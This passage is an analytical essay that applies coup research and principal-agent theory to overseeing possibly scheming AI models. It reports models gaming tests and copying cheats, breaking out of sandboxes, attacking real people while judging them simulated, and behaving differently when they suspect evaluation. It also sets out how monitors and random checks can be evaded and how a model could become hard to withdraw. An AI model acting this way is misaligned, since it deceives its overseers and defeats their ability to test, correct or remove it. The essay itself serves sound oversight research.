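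Counterweights can also make a failed coup bloodier. De Bruin warns that they give both sides an incentive to keep fighting, which can turn a coup into a civil war.

Most soldiers in a coup would rather not fight. Singh (2014), in *Seizing Power*, argues that officers mainly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making their victory look inevitable, often by taking over the radio station. The engineer at OpenAI faced a similar decision. The directors made the first announcement, but within three days they had reopened negotiations, changed interim chief executives and lost the support of one fellow director. Anyone waiting to see who would win had good reason to expect it to be Altman.

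### Timing, warning and half-measures

The evidence on coups suggests that an overseer should limit an agent's power before needing to use those limits. A counterweight provokes less resentment if it exists from the beginning, when nobody can read it as an accusation. For a board, the counterweights would be its own lawyers, its own line to senior staff and an agreed succession plan. If the overseer waits until it distrusts the agent, these measures will look like preparation for a dismissal and may prompt the agent to act first.

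Partial measures are most dangerous when they threaten the agent without weakening it. A ruler who announces a new guard that will take a year to train gives the generals a reason to revolt before it is ready. A partial measure is safer if it takes effect at once or if the agent loses little by accepting it. For example, an agent with nothing serious to hide loses little by accepting a duty to report.

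The cases of rulers and boards differ most in how safely the overseer can warn the agent before removing it. A general who learns that he is about to be dismissed may send tanks, so a ruler's survival can depend on secrecy. A chief executive can only lobby, resign or sue, so a board takes much less risk by giving a fair hearing. Colleagues and investors may also refuse to accept a dismissal without a hearing, whereas a dictator seldom has to persuade anyone that he followed a proper procedure. Boards should therefore be slower than rulers to treat surprise as essential. They can still briefly restrict the chief executive's access to records and money during an inquiry.

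Boards can't simply follow the lessons of coup research, because it measures how long rulers survive, and many rulers who survived should have fallen. An overseer also needs some protection against its own errors, and it would have none if it could remove anyone at any moment without resistance. The OpenAI employees who resisted the board may have blocked a justified dismissal or corrected a rash one, and the trial did not settle which.

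Evidence from boardrooms is much thinner. Companies usually announce a departure in a brief, agreed statement, and settlements often keep the participants quiet. Economists have large datasets of dismissed chief executives, but these rarely show what directors knew or whom they had consulted. A failed coup tends to be public because troops appear in the streets, but a board that tries to dismiss its chief executive and gives up normally leaves no public record. The OpenAI record exists only because the dismissal collapsed in public and a wealthy founder later sued, so quieter attempts may not fail in the same way or as often.

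## Do these lessons hold for AI models that may be scheming?

Chief executives, generals and fish sellers want things an overseer can take away, such as a job, a command or a day's earnings. A scheming AI model might want none of these and might be far more capable than the people checking it. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2019 about whether research on human agents applies to such models.

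### Does agency theory cover much smarter agents?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks these lessons hold for AI, and he finds them fairly reassuring. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responded to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a slow catastrophe in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson accepted that an agent who knows more than the principal can keep some extra gain, which economists call an agency rent. But he thought it plausible that the principal's losses to these rents grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. A principal who gets twice as much done would lose about twice as much to the agent and still come out ahead.

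Hanson pointed out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and that the rents these agents earn in the models are typically modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubted that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off on average. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is a radical exception should explain why.

In these models, a perfectly rational agent only picks the best option from a list, and the principal normally knows what is on the list. The chief executive in the cheap-talk example reasons flawlessly but can only send a message. Outside the models, skill often consists of finding an option nobody had listed, as the Chilean fish sellers did with their coolers. Economists have also written very few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have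 got away with it too, if* (2019) pointed out that a model can't show what happens as agents get smarter if every agent in it is already perfectly rational.

Armstrong objected that Hanson had looked at economics and ignored politics. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong thinks agents in business mostly stop short of this because institutions punish them if they go too far. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems too.

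A list of deposed child rulers is weak evidence that a wide gap in ability makes betrayal more likely on average. To show that, a historian would have to compare how often advisers deposed children with how often they deposed adults. But Hanson's average can hide the cases that matter most. A kingdom might do better under cleverer ministers in most reigns, but in a few the ministers might depose the king, who would then have no chance to correct his mistake.

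Modest rents could also become a serious problem if AI agents saved their gains and later used them for their own purposes. Agency models measure what the agent takes from the job but usually leave out what it does with its gains. So the theory supports Hanson where courts work and the principal knows roughly what the agent could do wrong. It gives little guidance when neither condition holds.

More recent authors have mostly borrowed from the human literature without treating it as a forecast. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, discuss systems in which one AI model hands out tasks to others. The supervising model doesn't see everything the others have read and can't interpret their internal workings, so it faces hidden information and hidden action much as an employer does. They argue that economists had already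 described the kinds of behaviour AI researchers now call scheming and worked out some remedies.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) draw on personnel security, the vetting and supervision of staff who have access to valuable things. They suggest classifying human and AI insiders by the same features, such as how covertly they act, how much access they have and whether an outsider directs them. Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so vetting them before they were hired would not have caught them. Testing an AI model before release may not be enough for the same reason. Martin and Mercer also warn that many established practices in personnel security have limited evidence behind them, so an AI developer that copies them may be relying on guesswork.

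### What could a model lose?

Rauba and colleagues use a gold mine to illustrate the standard remedy for hidden action. The employer can't see whether the miner works hard, but hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one in three to two in three. A $100 bonus, paid only after a rich find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

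It isn't clear what would replace the $100 for an AI model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that a principal who wants to change an AI agent's incentives would have to understand what motivates it or assume that it responds as a person would. They also note that a model's behaviour can vary when someone merely rephrases a request. That makes it hard to infer stable preferences from what the model does.

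If the agent doesn't care about penalties, random checks won't deter it. In the inspection game, random visits on one day in five were enough to deter the factory, but if the factory had nothing to lose, the inspector would have to come every day.

Random checks can still catch such an agent. Suppose an overseer examines a random tenth of a model's work and never misses a violation. The chance of catching at least one of $k$ violations is

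$$1 - 0.9^k$$

which is 65 percent for ten violations and 90 percent for 22. But it is only 10 percent for a single violation, and Axelrod's patient agent would commit only one, when the stakes were high enough.

A scheming model might have something to lose, since it could no longer pursue its aims if its developer discovered them and retrained or withdrew it. The threat of this would give the developer some leverage, but the history of purges suggests it is also dangerous, because a general who expects to lose his position has a reason to act first.

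### Replaying, reading and retraining

A developer can roughly recreate the situation in which a model made a bad decision and see what it does a second time, which a board can't do with its chief executive. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation and ran it again. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

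Rerunning a model gives an overseer something close to a proper sample. If $n$ independent runs show no misconduct, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that the rate under those conditions is below $3/n$. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is one case in 1,000, so a model that does a million tasks could still misbehave about 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

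Developers can also read much of a model's written reasoning and look for traces of its internal state, whereas an auditor has only the client's words and records. This advantage seems to be shrinking. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations could erode. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

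Retraining is the most unusual of these powers, because it lets an overseer try to change the agent's dispositions instead of its incentives. But it can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier research in which models trained under penalties for cheating learned to conceal it. If a retrained model passes the check, the developer has no easy way to tell whether it has become honest or learned to hide its cheating. The fish sellers similarly learned from each inspection where the inspectors looked.

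### When the model suspects a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised one published test. A capable model may recognise a test just because the situation looks artificial, even if nobody has described the test to it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

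Considering the possibility is different from acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure the latter by having an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state go through transcripts of its behavioural audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these results from the company's own documentation:

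| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These scores don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of this, so readers can't work out how much to discount its other safety results.

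Good test results could need a large discount if the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). That would be a large improvement if it held outside the test. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, Anthropic and AISI already disagreed about whether better training or test awareness explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum,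 2026).

The 96 percent figure sounds fatal to testing, but its importance depends on a number that nobody has published alongside it, namely how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. Imagine a scheming model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test. Let $s_T$ be the share of tests in which it is suspicious and $s_R$ the share of real tasks. Misconduct will then be

$$\frac{1 - s_R}{1 - s_T}$$

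times as common in real use as in testing. If the model is suspicious in 96 percent of tests and 95 percent of real tasks, the ratio is only 1.25. Its constant suspicion would keep it in line, as unpredictable visits do with the factory. If it is suspicious in only 10 percent of real tasks, misconduct will be more than 22 times as common there, and a good test result will mean very little.

People usually behave better when they think somebody is watching, but a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that its actions hurt nobody. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model drew that conclusion about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice will learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, because a scheming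 model has an obvious reason to fake good behaviour and usually no reason to fake bad behaviour.

### Many copies of one agent

Organisations often guard against a dishonest employee by requiring a second person to approve what the first has done. Suppose each employee has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. Both members of a pair will be disloyal only 0.25 percent of the time. If the pair are copies of one model with the same aims, the figure is 5 percent, and the second signature adds nothing. In general, if $p$ is the chance that one agent is disloyal and $\rho$ the correlation between the two, the chance that both are disloyal is

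$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1 - p)$$

A correlation of 0.5 already gives 2.6 percent, about ten times the figure for independent employees.

Informants become scarcer for the same reason. Ten human conspirators will often include somebody with a conscience or a grudge, but ten copies of a model might all keep quiet. Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes agency relations harder, so on this point the literature he relies on is less reassuring than his conclusion.

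The similarity between copies of a model also helps the overseer. A developer that catches one copy scheming has learned about all of them and can retrain or withdraw them together, while a bank that catches one teller stealing has learned little about the others.

Copies of a model sometimes act differently because they see different things. Vaid's experiments measured how much identical models' behavior depended on what they saw other agents do.

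### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four in five of them running on the same OpenAI model.

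When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An overseer who had tested the agents one at a time would have expected two of them to both cheat about 0.5 percent of the time, but the rate would be closer to 88 percent in a team with an accepted cheat on the record.

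Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. Most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

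Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that the label may work as permission. Agents often cited it in their written reasoning, and telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, with no example to copy. The second is that every honest program failed, so even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass. That would explain why rejection alone did so little to stop the cheating from spreading, and it suggests that overseers should be careful about leaving caught violations where other agents can study them. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting them would stop the spread.

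Warnings worked much better early, before the record contained a verdict accepting the cheat. When an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict, compared with 82 percent if it already contained an accepting one. In networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbours, three rounds after cheating first appeared it had reached 30 percent if honest agents kept silent and 12 percent if they posted warnings.

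Seventy percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. But the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and all 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem in the large networks followed the rule. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

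None of this was scheming. The agents left their code where teammates could read it, and many openly gave the acceptance as their reason. The results show no sign of a hidden aim that lasted beyond the task. A scheming model would presumably be more careful about what it left in a shared record. The experiments matter for scheming mainly because they show that identical models can change their behavior together, without retraining, in response to something that a test of a single model would miss.

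### Faster than people can read

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while preparing material to share with METR, the outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and nothing else as serious turned up.

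Reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 850 people a full year, so Anthropic could hardly have done the job without AI. But it used Claude to examine Claude's own conduct, which is like a board asking the finance department to audit itself. METR's part is encouraging, because the prospect of showing records to an outsider led Anthropic to find something before METR had read any of them.

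An AI's speed is less of a problem when its plans take a long time to carry out. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* gives the example of a factory that an AI system designs in five minutes. Building it will still take months or years, so the owners lose little by spending a month checking the plans. The article argues that most ways of supervising people should work on AI agents, and that some should work better. For example, an employee needs access to many things over a week, while a company can create a separate copy of an AI agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

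A reader of that article objected that such limits might not hold against a highly capable system, which could also persuade people to approve its plans. The objection seems right for the most capable systems, and the article's author says he does not believe in superintelligence. The article's argument is also weaker for work done entirely on computers, such as AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up that research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3.

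That acceleration points to a difference from almost every human case. Chief executives and weapons scientists know more than their overseers, but they don't become much cleverer from one year to the next, as new models may. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. The fact that a check worked on last year's model is therefore only moderate evidence that it will work on this year's.

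Overseers can sometimes check the work of a more capable agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check line by line. Someone who can't follow the proof can still find out whether it is valid. Overseers have no such checker for most of what they want to know, such as whether a business plan is sound or a model is honest.

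### Lessons that carry over

Independent evidence is at least as important with models as with people. A model's account of its own conduct comes from the agent being checked, and the grounds Mythos 5 gave for attacking, for example, were invalid. Records that the model cannot write or edit are better evidence, and developers can collect far more of them than any bank regulator could.

Displacement also applies to AI models, because it doesn't depend on human motives. A model can neglect whatever its training and tests leave out, just as a mechanic neglects servicing when her manager counts only repairs. The check on Vaid's agents measured whether their code passed, and many wrote code that passed without solving the problem. An overseer still needs to measure a few outcomes that the check doesn't cover.

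False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of transcripts grows. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these cases but flags 1 percent of the other transcripts. In a million transcripts, it will raise about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than ten will be real. A second monitor of the same quality would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still catch about nine of the real cases, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

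Overseers of AI can also repeat the error that analysts made about Iraq. If they treat bad conduct in a test as proof that a model is dangerous, and good conduct as proof only that it recognised the test, no result can reassure them. As with Iraq's missing records, the remedy is to ask how often an honest model and a scheming one would each produce the same result. Anthropic, for example, did revise its estimate of risk, raising its rating in August. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

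### Lessons that need a condition that may fail

Unpredictable checks work on people who can't tell when they are being checked and who fear the consequences. Overseers can't safely assume either of these things about a model. Varying the timing of a test achieves little if the model can recognise the test from its content, so overseers have to make tests resemble real work or check real work directly.

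Separating the monitor from the agent depends on the two having different interests. In Gujarat, the researchers achieved this by changing who chose and paid the auditors. An AI monitor isn't paid, so its independence depends instead on whether it shares the aims or blind spots of the model it watches. AISI reports that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. A monitor from a different developer would probably share fewer of the agent's flaws, but a company may not want to give a competitor's model access to its confidential work. A weaker monitor might be easier to trust, but the agent might also fool it more easily.

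Informants can help if some agents are honest and speak early enough. Vaid's warnings came from such agents. Developers can't count on finding an honest agent among copies that share a hidden aim, but they can at least make sure that any warning reaches people before anyone approves the work.

An organisation is ready to withdraw a system only if it can manage without that system. In one respect a model is easier to remove than a chief executive, because the developer can keep a copy and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. A false alarm therefore does less harm, and there is much less reason to wait for conclusive evidence. But OpenAI's directors couldn't make Sam Altman's dismissal last, because the company depended on people who wanted him back. A model could also be hard to remove, without organising any resistance, if customers pay for it and engineers can no longer meet their deadlines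 without it. To be able to withdraw a newer model, a developer has to keep an older system or a human team that can do the essential work, even while it still trusts the newer one.

### Lessons that do not apply

Much of the advice about pay has no obvious counterpart for AI models because it works through money and careers. Examples include paying inspectors a secret premium, barring them from later jobs with the firms they inspect, and rewarding informants with a share of the fine. Resentment is probably also a smaller worry, since a developer can start a fresh copy that has no memory of the last check. However, a later model might learn about the check from its training data.

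Professional ethics may have a closer counterpart in AI than pay does. Arrow observed that doctors' training in ethics does much of what economists expect fees to do, and developers try to train models to behave well for its own sake. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted by cheema, asks them to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat in Vaid's experiments may be partly due to such training, though Vaid did not test this. Patients have generations of experience with doctors, whose working conditions changed little from one decade to the next. But the first Claude model trained on the current constitution appeared less than a year ago, and several more capable ones have already replaced it.
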